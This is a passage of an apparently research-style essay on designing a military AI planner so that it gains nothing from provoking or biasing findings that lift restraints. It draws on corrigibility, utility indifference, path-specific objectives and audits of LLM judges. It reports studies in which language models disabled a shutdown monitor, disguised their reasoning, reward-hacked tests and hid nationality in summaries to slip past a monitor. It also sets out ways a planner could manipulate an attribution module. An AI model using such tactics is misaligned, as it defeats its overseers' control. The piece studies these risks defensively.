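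People show a similar effect. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders, and deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day training workshop, returned weeks later to meet a real lawyer, and each scored the same four files with two standard tools for predicting reoffending.

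Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side would have scored an offender higher than about 80 per cent of experts on the defence side. Not every expert showed the bias, and Murrie believes that most people in the field try to be objective. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the same association, reports that the gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two instruments. Judging whether Red acted "deliberately" is more like using the subjective instrument than filling in a checklist, so Blue should expect more bias there than in judging whether a signal was present.

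The experiment suggests that an analyst on the campaign staff may favour the staff's interests even without a reward. Blue could hide the sides as well as the stakes by giving the module a file about "operator A" and "state B". Hiding the sides well is hard, because an orbit identifies a satellite and a capable language model may infer the rest. Blue could also mix in many outages for which a finding would release nothing. The module could then infer that it was working for Blue, but not whether a particular answer mattered.

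### How the planner's influence gets back in

Engineers often train connected components together, adjusting all of them to raise the final score. If Blue trained the module and the planner this way, training would push the module towards answers that raise the planner's score. Blue can prevent this by freezing the module while it trains the planner.

The planner could also bias the module more slowly, through its training labels. Few real satellite failures have a known cause, so Blue's engineers may be tempted to train the module on past findings. If the planner's summaries had persuaded officers to sign some false findings, the module would learn to repeat those errors, and it would appear accurate when the engineers tested it on other findings produced the same way. Training on simulated outages avoids this problem because their causes are known, but the module will then be only as good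 as the simulation.

The planner can also influence a well-trained module through the wording of the file. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as migrating a database or fixing a software fault. The judges could investigate by running code, querying databases and opening files. Each judge first reached a verdict without any hint. The researchers then added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This false claim overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

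In 67 to 75 per cent of the reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of them. Both models were more likely to defer in the runs where they investigated longer. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. A cover sheet from Blue's planner stating that "initial review indicates hostile interference" could therefore lead a module to abandon a correct verdict, even if it had all the telemetry and had read it correctly.

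Brown and colleagues told one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should not defer to one. With this warning, the note overturned 5 per cent of correct verdicts, down from 18 per cent, but it also corrected only 12 per cent of wrong verdicts, down from 30 per cent. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect.

Blue can partly avoid the trade-off by removing conclusions from the file and keeping observations. In a related test, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. The planner may have useful information, such as that Red moved a jamming unit the day before, and it can submit that fact without its interpretation. A clerk or a simple program would have to enforce the distinction, because a planner can include a conclusion in an observation by writing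 "the attacking unit" instead of "the unit".

A shared base model is a problem even when the file is clean. Blue might build the planner and the module from the same language model because it has approved only one for secret work. If that model tends to treat silence as an attack, the module will confirm the planner's error, and the officer should count their matching judgements as one. The planner could also test different wordings on itself to find out which would persuade the module.

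Brown and colleagues' results show a faint sign of a related problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up fewer correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of tasks where Sonnet 4.6 had also done the work under review. The researchers note that this is consistent with a judge favouring its own output, but a difference between two models on two sets of tasks could have other causes. Using different base models would reduce shared errors, but some would remain if both models had learned from largely the same text.

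### Asking until the answer is yes

If the planner can resubmit a case and the module's answers vary, each resubmission gives the planner another chance at a finding that the enemy committed a violation. It is hard to decide whether the module should be given its earlier answers.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier score affects a new one. Eight language models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark. Over 185,271 valid judgements, seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when the prompt included this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Because the prompt changed several things at once,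 the drop cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone.

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had already labelled. When GPT-4.1 was shown a wrong earlier label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages (about 10 per cent) that it had otherwise classified correctly. It corrected 22 per cent of an older classifier's errors when the old label was hidden and 11 per cent when the label was visible. A warning to ignore such information helped with the compliance labels but not in a separate scoring test. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant information.

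If Blue follows that advice, each judgement becomes more independent, which lets the planner gain by asking repeatedly. If the module's answers vary as much as the competing assessments did in the earlier example, where the correct probability was 0.25, the highest of twenty answers will average about 0.68. A module that could see its nineteen earlier refusals would probably refuse again. That would protect Blue from a planner that keeps asking, but it would also make the module more likely to miss new evidence of an attack.

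Blue can avoid this by keeping the history outside the module. A log records every request about an incident, rejects a new one unless the file contains new evidence, and gives the officer all the answers instead of only the latest or the highest. If he averages the log-odds of twenty independent answers, the resulting probability will lie between 0.21 and 0.29 about two times in three. The twenty requests then improve his estimate instead of misleading him, although averaging doesn't correct an error that the module makes every time. The log has to group requests by event. Otherwise, the planner can present the same silence as a communications fault one hour and a loss of tracking the next.

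### Who chooses what to look for

If Blue ordered the planner to hand over everything it collects, the planner could still bias the file by choosing what to collect. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) proves that a biased sender will pass on everything it learns if it can always choose to learn less using fewer resources, because it has no reason to spend resources on information it would only withhold. The planner would therefore submit a complete and truthful file, and the bias would lie in its decision not to order a radar search. An auditor who compared the file with the planner's records would find nothing missing.

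The officer's scepticism may lead the planner to collect more useful information. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert whose interests partly match the decision-maker's chooses what to learn about each side's preferred action. If the expert also makes the decision, he learns only what serves himself. If he has to persuade a decision-maker who discounts self-serving advice, in some problems he gathers information equally useful to both, and the decision-maker then does better by keeping the decision. This gives Blue a reason to deny the planner any authority over findings, even where it can't take the sensors away. But the result depends on partly shared interests, and a planner whose threshold is zero shares hardly any interest in whether the finding is true.

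It is safer not to let the planner choose the sensors. Blue could write a fixed collection list in peacetime, under which every satellite that goes silent gets a radar search for debris, a space-weather check and a sweep for radio signals, whatever the planner thinks the cause is. These checks may take aircraft that the planner needs over the front that night. The list will also fit some incidents badly, so an officer may be allowed to add to it, but should do so without asking the planner which sensor to use.

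### Attribution without a say in the response

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, has split these tasks in its work on Syria. According to the OPCW, its Fact-Finding Mission determines whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons but has no mandate to identify who did. A separate Investigation and Identification Team looks for the perpetrators. A founding note, OPCW (2019), limits the team to Syrian incidents where the mission has established use or likely use and an earlier joint OPCW-UN body had not concluded who was responsible. The team therefore cannot start with an unexamined event and ask whether a particular government was responsible.

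The team doesn't choose the response either. It is not a court or a prosecutor, as OPCW (2023) said when announcing the team's third report. Director-General Fernando Arias said then that it was "up to the international community to take action". The team has blamed different parties, including Syria for attacks in 2017 and, according to OPCW's news page *Investigation and Identification Team (IIT)*, the armed group ISIL for one at Marea in 2015. This is mild evidence that the team has no fixed preference for one answer.

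The separation is less complete than Blue would need, because the investigators know what a finding can lead to. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* explains that their report opens the way for other treaty members to hold the accused state to account. The investigation behind the third report also took nearly two years, from January 2021 to December 2022, and Blue's officer may have only a few hours.

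The earlier joint body's fate also shows that an attributor with no stake in the response can still be vulnerable to those who have one. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* recounts that the body implicated the Syrian government in four of the six chemical incidents it investigated. Russia then vetoed the extension of its mandate in 2017, and OPCW members had to vote the following year to create the present team. Blue's commanders could put the opposite pressure on an attribution module. If they replaced modules that too often declined to find a violation, they would end up with one that finds violations readily, even though each module had tried to be accurate. The staff whose plans depend on the module's answer should therefore not have the power to appoint or dismiss it.

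### What an honest module cannot prevent

Suppose Blue's module is accurate, has no information about the stakes, and can't be influenced by the planner's notes or repeated requests. Its findings will then depend on the evidence, which depends partly on what Blue's forces do. Separation has removed the links that ran through the module's judgement, but the planner still proposes those forces' actions, so its proposals can still affect the finding, and therefore its score, through the causal chain described earlier.

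The planner could route more military traffic through satellites that pass over the front, where interference from Red's drone jammers often spills over into satellite links. More links would drop, and each outage would be real. Even an unbiased module would then make more false findings, because it would have more incidents to judge. The plan would also have a plausible military purpose, since Blue's troops at the front need the bandwidth.

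A more accurate module can make provocation more rewarding. Suppose that flying Blue's satellites close to Red's raises the chance of a real attack from 2 to 10 per cent, and that release is worth 15 points. With a module that detects half of all attacks and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the manoeuvre raises the planner's expected score by 15 × 0.08 × (0.50 − 0.05), or 0.54 points. If Blue improves the module to detect 90 per cent of attacks, the gain rises to 1.02 points. With each extra attack that the module detected, Blue would lose a restraint that Red had kept until the manoeuvre.

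Blue could extend the separation by having someone else approve satellite movements and traffic routes. But almost anything a planner does in a war may affect what Red does or what Blue's sensors record, so Blue cannot take all such decisions away from the planner and still use it to plan. As long as release raises its score, the planner has an incentive to choose actions that make a finding of a violation more likely, even if the module that makes the finding is unbiased.

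## Removing the planner's reward for release

Blue can leave the planner's job as it is and change how it scores plans. Suppose the planner is comparing two plans for the coming week. The quiet plan leaves Blue's satellites where they are. It scores 60 if the restraint holds and 75 if Blue lifts it, and it carries a 10 per cent chance of a finding that lifts it. The provocative plan flies some of Blue's satellites close to Red's, which costs a little coverage of the front. It scores 58 restrained and 73 released, but it raises the chance of release to 50 per cent. The expected scores are

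quiet: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 75 = 61.5

provocative: 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 73 = 65.5

The planner therefore chooses the provocative plan, even though it is two points worse whether or not Blue lifts the restraint. The plan's only advantage is that it makes release more likely.

Blue's engineers could remove this advantage in three ways. They could score every plan as if the constraint held. They could let the planner count what it achieves after release, but subtract the release value, which is 15 points under both plans. Or they could score every plan using the chance of release under some default action, even if the plan changes the real chance. If the default is to leave the satellites alone, that chance is 10 per cent.

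| How the planner scores a plan | Quiet plan | Provocative plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected score | 61.5 | 65.5 |
| As if restrained | 60 | 58 |
| Release value subtracted on release | 60 | 58 |
| Chance of release fixed at 10 per cent | 61.5 | 59.5 |

Each correction makes the quiet plan the better choice. Scoring as if restrained is the simplest, but under it jamming never adds to the planner's score, so the planner will keep leaving Red's satellites alone even after Red has really attacked and Blue wants a response.

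### Subtracting the release value

The subtraction comes from research on shutting AI systems down. An agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off if it would lose reward, and to provoke them into it if it would gain. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference as an answer in 2010. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the principle as giving an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. Designers usually have to add reward to make up for what the agent loses by shutting down, but Blue's engineers would have to subtract reward because their planner gains from release.

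*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with a problem much like that of Blue's planner. At the door of a concert, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point whenever it checks someone's ID, and a point whenever a human inspector, who checks 1 per cent of visitors, catches a wrong decision. At the bar it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to someone without. Half the visitors are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. If only points from the door count, the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough. If points from the bar count too, it gives wristbands to everybody, which raises its average from about 0.50 to 0.99 points per visitor. The paper's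 correction cancels the points the robot would gain at the bar by giving out extra wristbands. The robot then goes back to judging by looks, and still serves whoever has a wristband.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a formula for the correction. In Blue's case, the planner would receive its released score plus

f(plan) = E[restrained score | no finding] − E[released score | finding]

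For the quiet plan this is 60 − 75, or −15. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction will not sacrifice anything, however small, just to change the chance of the event. Blue's planner would therefore not give up two points of ground to provoke Red. The correction also depends only on the plan chosen before release. The planner cannot change it afterwards, so it still does best by finding the best jamming plan.

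The engineers have to subtract the right amount. If they subtract 10 points, the planner still gains five on every release and both plans score 60.5. If they subtract less than that, the provocative plan scores higher again. If they subtract 20, every finding lowers the planner's score by five points, so it gains by preventing findings even when Red has attacked, for instance by leaving the tracking radar unused. Because release value changes during a war, the planner would have to search twice at each release, with and without jamming, to calculate the current value.

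The formula has another fault, which would be serious in a war. It credits the planner with the average restrained score in cases where no finding occurs. A planner can raise that average by causing a finding whenever things go badly. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent builds a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula credits the agent with 10 points either way, instead of an average of 5.

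Suppose the quiet plan's 60 points are an average of 80 in dry weather and 40 in rain, with dry weather and rain equally likely. A planner that secured a finding whenever it rained would get credit for 80 points, so the correction would give it a reason to seek release exactly when Blue was losing. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would otherwise have happened in the same circumstances might fix this. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate their correction from everything that has happened up to the change. Blue's planner would then get 40 points in the rain with or without a finding, and its average would stay at 60.

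### Fixing the chance of release

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) provide the general method behind the fixed chance in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (designers find it hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence over it can easily do harm). Their main example is the preferences of an article recommender's users.

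Blue's finding is delicate in this sense. Blue wants a correct finding, but nobody can look up the truth when calculating the score, so Blue cannot sensibly reward the planner for findings or for their absence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also count a state as subtle if designers choose to leave it out of the reward to keep roles separate, as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

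To apply a path-specific objective, which counts effects only along permitted causal routes, the engineers choose a default action and work out what the delicate state would have been under it. They then score every other action with the delicate state held at that value:

score of a = U(a, π, Z under ā)

Here U is the utility, a is the action under consideration, and π is the policy that the agent expects to follow later. Z is the delicate state and ā is the default action. For Blue, Z is the finding, and the formula becomes

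score of a plan = (1 − q) × restrained score + q × released score

where q is the chance of release under the default. With q at 0.10, the quiet plan scores 61.5 and the provocative plan 59.5.

Under this objective, the planner has no instrumental control incentive on the finding. Such an incentive requires a causal path from the planner's decision, through the finding, to the score. The objective uses the same q for every plan, as if the decision had no effect on the finding. The finding still affects the score, because it changes what the planner can achieve. The planner therefore has a reason to take findings into account but not to influence them.

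Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show the difference in a small simulation. An agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent takes the long path. The researchers then gave this agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and when it did, it used the short path. Blue's planner would likewise not seek a finding, but it would make full use of one, whether true or false.

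The engineers should choose the finding, rather than Red's conduct, as the delicate variable. If they chose Red's conduct, the planner would score every plan as if Red behaved as it would under the default. The score would then leave out the harm from an attack that Blue provoked and the benefit of deterring one. Holding only the finding fixed keeps both effects in the score, so a provocative plan still loses points for the satellites that Red destroys.

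The default action does not have to be a good plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke also correct their robot with a default of checking every visitor's ID. This would be inefficient, but every adult would get a wristband and nobody else would, so the robot's reward for a drink depends on the visitor's age and not on the wristband the robot handed out. It gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Blue could use a default that leaves the satellites where they are and runs every check on its fixed collection list. The value of q would then be the chance that a thorough inquiry found a violation Blue had done nothing to provoke.

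Carefully simulating the default may be too much work in the middle of a war. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest two easier methods: using a simple rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its present value. While the restraint is in force, the present value is "no finding", so q is zero and the plans score 60 and 58. Scoring plans as if the restraint still applied is therefore the simplest path-specific objective. If the planner recalculates at every decision, the present value changes once an officer signs a finding, and jamming plans start to count.

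Whichever method the engineers use, the default must not depend on what the planner does. Estimating q from last month's findings would break this condition. If the planner's earlier plans had pushed the rate of findings to 50 per cent, q would be 0.50 and the quiet plan would score 67.5, six points more than before. The planner would then be able to raise next month's score by provoking Red now.

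### Three conditions

A path-specific objective removes the planner's motive to influence the finding, but the plan may still influence it as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They tested the method in a setting that lacked stability, a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. It could not stop the drift, because even random recommendations caused some.

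Blue's communications over the front are probably unstable too, because extra traffic there will cause more false findings even if the planner gains nothing from them.

The causal model must also be right. Suppose Blue's officers relax the rules as soon as someone reports suspected interference, before any formal finding, and this adds 5 points to a plan's score. The quiet plan produces such a report 20 per cent of the time and the provocative plan 80 per cent. If the engineers hold only the chance of a formal finding fixed, the quiet plan scores 62.5 and the provocative plan 63.5. The planner now gains from reports of suspected interference instead of from a formal finding, because the causal diagram left those reports out.

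The last difficulty is that, to score the provocative plan exactly, the engineers need to know what the finding would have been under the default on the same night, while everything else followed the provocative plan. They can't observe this directly, because Blue can't both move its satellites and leave them in place on one night. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. A simulator can, under further assumptions, because the engineers can replay the same war with the same chance events, once for each action, and copy the finding from the default run into the provocative one. The score will be only as accurate as the simulator's model of how officers reach findings and how Red reacts.

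### Tests with language models

Two recent studies tried related corrections on language models, though neither involved military planning. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with an agent that might resist an update to its goals, including a shutdown. The method lets the agent refuse the update without penalty. It then scores each action by what the agent would expect to achieve if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent gains nothing by trying to prevent the update, because its actions are already scored as if the update did not happen. The equivalent for Blue is to score the planner as if it had declined the release.

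Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the corrected goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to about zero. The correction removed the models' motive for avoiding shutdown but otherwise changed their behaviour little, and they still tried to exploit the tests in 92 per cent of cases.

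This is encouraging for Blue, with two reservations. Hudson applied the correction to the language models through the prompt, not through training, and the models may have responded partly to what the wording implied the researcher wanted. The experiment also tested only an event that the models stood to lose from, though the same arithmetic applies to an event that benefits the agent.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a closer parallel to the link between a planner's summary and its later plan. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

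Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the first step for the success of the second. The model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary without the monitor detecting it. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. Under the alternative method, MONA, the model learned each step only from the reward for that step, which could include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be later. The hidden signals did not develop, and the model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

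The model went back to encoding nationality when the researchers based their approval of each summary on results, passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarding it if the decision turned out well. For Blue, this means that whoever grades the planner's satellite summaries must judge them as summaries, without looking at how well the resulting campaign went. The planner could still gain by writing what that grader likes to read. It would also miss any honest improvements that it could learn only from results, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that their method may reduce performance in this way.

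### False findings that cost the planner nothing

Removing a planner's reason to cause a false finding does not give it a reason to prevent one. Suppose a third option, the bandwidth plan, sends more traffic through the satellites over the front. It scores 60.1 restrained and 75.1 released, and interference from Red's drone jammers raises the chance of a false finding to 90 per cent. All three corrections still rank it above the quiet plan, by a tenth of a point. For that small gain, Blue would very probably lose a restraint that Red was still observing.

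The proof about costs implies that an agent that will give up none of its score to bring an event about will give up none to avert it either. Blue's planner would not give up a tenth of a point to lend the tracking radar for a debris search, even if the search would clear Red. *Human Control* (2023) shows that utility indifference keeps a shutdown instruction working only under several assumptions, including that the agent's other aims already leave the human vigilant and able to give the instruction. That assumption fails when the officer's radar is busy elsewhere, because the officer is then not vigilant in any useful sense.

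*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also points out that the correction does not cancel a separate incentive already in the original reward. It proposes building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button uses substantial resources. Blue could similarly penalize the planner for traffic over the front or for moving satellites near Red's. This works for the kinds of interference that the engineers think of, and they would have to set the size of each penalty by judgement.

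Blue might instead rank its aims. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across the class of problems it studies, an agent that maximises one running total of reward cannot meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for accepting shutdown. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so that the safety rewards rule out actions before the task reward counts. Blue's version could discard every plan with more than a 15 per cent chance of a false or provoked finding, and then compare the remaining plans by ground held. This would eliminate both the bandwidth plan and the provocative plan. Somebody other than the planner would have to estimate the chances. The limit would also have to exclude correct findings of unprovoked attacks, because otherwise the planner would favour plans under which Blue failed to notice when Red attacked.

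Complete indifference may not be the right target. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent may do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Release adds options, whereas shutdown removes them, so the corresponding exception for Blue would let the planner try to avoid release. It could keep its satellites away from Red's or ask for an additional check. It still should not be able to cancel a check or withhold a reading, since doing so would also hide real violations.

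### Preparing for a release that does not count

A fair objection to these corrections is that they make the planner bad at released operations. For example, a standby plan that keeps two jamming aircraft near the front in case Red attacks scores 85 released but only 59 restrained, because the aircraft can't do other work. Scoring plans as if restrained and subtracting the release value both favour the quiet plan by a point. If Red then attacks, Blue gets 75 instead of the standby plan's 85.

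The loss could be much larger. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent prefers the action that is better in the ordinary case, even if the advantage is tiny and the harm in the other case is enormous. In their example, an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a construction project will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines stop when people press the shutdown button. A planner that learns by practice would have another weakness, because it would have little reason to become skilled at jamming.

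Fixing the chance of release deals with part of this objection. With q fixed at 0.10, the standby plan scores 61.6 and the quiet plan 61.5, so the planner keeps the aircraft ready. The two plans score equally when q is 1/11, about 9 per cent. The planner prepares for release about as much as the default chance justifies and gains nothing by raising the real chance. The value of q affects this choice because the two plans have different release values, but it did not affect the choice between the quiet and provocative plans, whose release values are equal.

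The other answer is to use a separate planner for released operations. The restrained planner's score covers only restrained warfare, and its work ends at release. The released planner starts only after an authorised person has signed the finding, so it cannot influence that finding. It takes the position of both sides' forces as given, and it trains only on simulated wars that begin with the restraint already lifted. Using one robot at the door and another at the bar would solve the concert robot's problem in the same way.

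The released planner would start from the position the restrained planner left, which in this example has no jamming aircraft near the front. Blue's staff could order two jamming aircraft to stand by and require the restrained planner to plan without them. People would then decide how much ground to give up for readiness, as they probably should.

The separation also fails if the two planners share a final score. Engineers who train them together to win wars will teach the restrained planner to hand over early, because its partner does better. A milder version arises if the released planner prepares contingency plans in advance and the restrained planner can see their scores. Kanchi's agents interfered with each other most often when the software listed interference as an option and described its effect. Blue should therefore keep those plans sealed until release from both the restrained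 planner and the officer who signs the findings.

If Blue restores the restraint when Red stops its violations, the released planner, once running, will lose its jamming options when there is evidence that Red has stopped. It would therefore gain from interpreting an ambiguous outage as a new attack. Blue would need to apply the same correction again, using a default to fix the chance of continued release, and keep this planner away from the evidence too.

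### Choosing planners by their results

Blue's engineers may remove the reward from training, but its commanders may then restore it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where an agent played each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward in the current round and raised it in the next. The agent learned only from the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect. The researchers then trained several agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents could now learn to cooperate with their future selves, even though the reward in each round was the same as before, because selection favored agents that had benefited from their earlier choices, and the agents' own learning ignored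 those benefits.

A commander who keeps whichever planner holds the most ground favors provocation just as uncorrected training does, even when choosing among planners whose training was corrected. If the exercise results include ground won by jamming, the provocative planner averages 65.5 and the quiet one 61.5, so the commander wrongly keeps the provocative planner.

The selection score therefore needs the correction as much as the training reward does. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt corrected the selection score in their simulation of recommendation systems, where the best systems also replaced the worst. They ranked the systems by how they would have scored if users' tastes had followed the default. Krueger and colleagues had instead rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests, but Farquhar,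 Carey and Everitt later found that in the recommendation simulation it slowed the drift at first and increased it in the end.

In exercises, Blue's umpires could decide release at random, lifting the restraint in one exercise out of ten regardless of what the planner did. The quiet planner would then average 61.5 and the provocative one 59.5. Officers would have to practise making findings in separate exercises, because their findings would have no effect in these.

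Nobody can randomize release in a real war, so Blue's commanders will know afterwards how much ground each planner held, but not how much it would have held under the restraint. They could ask for an estimate of the latter at every release and judge the planners by it. A planner that supplied its own estimate would gain by inflating it, so a separate model would have to make the estimate before anyone knew the results of the jamming.

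## Auditing findings of violation

Blue can separate attribution from planning and correct the planner's score, but its staff will not know whether these measures work until auditors examine the resulting findings. They can do this only if Blue kept the right records at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct months later what an officer knew on a particular night or which plans the planner had ready.

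### What Blue has to record

Auditors first need the evidence that the officer and the attribution module had when they decided, with the time each item arrived. Later evidence may help establish what happened to the satellite, but it could not have informed the decision. The record also has to show whether anyone searched for debris, because "no debris recorded" is true both when a search found nothing and when nobody searched. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how a gap like this can mislead. AI judges had to spot outdated documents using an incomplete record of amendments. They caught fewer when the record correctly stated that it listed no replacement.

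The file should include the exact wording of the rule in force that day and any guidance on what "deliberately" meant. It should also record the estimated probability of an attack before and after each new report. If an officer's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.90 after four reports, auditors can then check whether he counted the same telemetry four times.

Blue should log every request to the attribution module and every answer, and keep each version of the module that gave an answer. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which proposes rights for people assessed by algorithms, argues that an organisation must run any test with altered inputs on the model version that made the decision. It compares this requirement to a legal doctrine under which a court may hold the loss of evidence against whoever should have preserved it. Blue could similarly treat a finding as unsupported if its staff can't produce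 the module version that made it.

The record should also include the explanations that the module or the officer rejected, and why they were rejected. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had AI judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Judges that took a side when they should not have taken one had usually listed the contrary evidence, although two open-weight models had done so in only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases. With such a list on file, an auditor can see that the officer knew of a debris warning and overrode it.

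Finally, auditors need the plans that depended on the finding, their scores, and the names of everyone who could see them. These plans show how much Blue stood to gain from release that night. Blue should seal them in a separate file, for the same reason it keeps them from the module.

The timing of the module's notes also matters. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models compare pairs of summaries with false labels for the kind of software that wrote them, then revealed the true labels. Models that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. Models that first had to write notes with quotations, which they could not edit later, changed it in 5 to 22 per cent. Telling the models to reason through set criteria, without locking the notes, made almost no difference. The study gives no confidence intervals,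 but locking notes takes little effort.

### The same evidence with different stakes

To test whether stakes affect findings, auditors can take the file on one incident and make four versions with identical evidence. One has a note that a finding would unlock a plan worth 30 extra points, and another has a note that it would unlock nothing useful. The third has an irrelevant note of the same length, and the fourth has no note. The auditors run each version several times, with a fresh copy of the module each time, and compare how often it finds a violation. More findings in the 30-point version than in the others would indicate bias.

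A properly separated module never receives such notes, so its passing this test doesn't show that the whole process is unbiased. In exercises, auditors should also change the stakes shown to the planner and let its summaries and sensor requests reach the officer as usual.

Chance could produce the same result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same 500 pairs of answers several times under unchanged instructions. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome changed on 21.2 per cent of the pairs, mostly close calls. To account for this, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) counts only the changes beyond those that occur when the original prompt is repeated. It also found that notes about who supposedly wrote an answer changed no more verdicts than a neutral note, so Blue needs the version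 with an irrelevant note.

The stakes can also be legitimate evidence of a violation. If the note says that Blue's line is about to break, Red is probably attacking on the ground and may well be attacking satellites too. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing something Red doesn't know, such as how many of Blue's jamming aircraft are fit to fly.

Auditors can apply the same test to a real finding. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies it to job applications, using two queries per decision, one with stand-ins for protected traits neutralised. The method flags only decisions whose outcome changes, and it can't detect an influence that nobody thought to vary. Two queries would not be enough for a module whose answers change between identical runs.

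### How many cases the test needs

The largest fall that Gupta and colleagues found on their safety benchmarks, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, gives an idea of the effect size that Blue's auditors might look for. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With two independent groups of files, the number needed in each is roughly

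n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.331 × 0.669 + 0.233 × 0.767) / (0.331 − 0.233)² ≈ 327

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 330, or 660 files in all.

Using the same files in both conditions reduces this, because the files no longer differ between groups. Gupta and colleagues did so, with about 150 responses in this comparison. The number of files Blue needs then depends on how many verdicts change in either direction. Blue needs about 160 files if one in five verdicts changes, and about 240 if three in ten change.

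Auditors will have to construct most of their cases, because a war is unlikely to produce 160 incidents in which a satellite goes silent. With 24 real incidents, half at high stakes and half at low, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the rate of findings only if it were very large, such as a rise from 20 to 75 per cent.

Constructed cases may be too tidy or omit the contradictory reports that arrive during a real battle. Auditors can make the cases more realistic by starting from peacetime failures with known causes and altering the details. They can also ask a second model to tell real files from constructed ones. If it does much better than chance, the module may be able to tell them apart too, and the module's results on constructed files may not carry over to the war.

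### Planted cases with known answers

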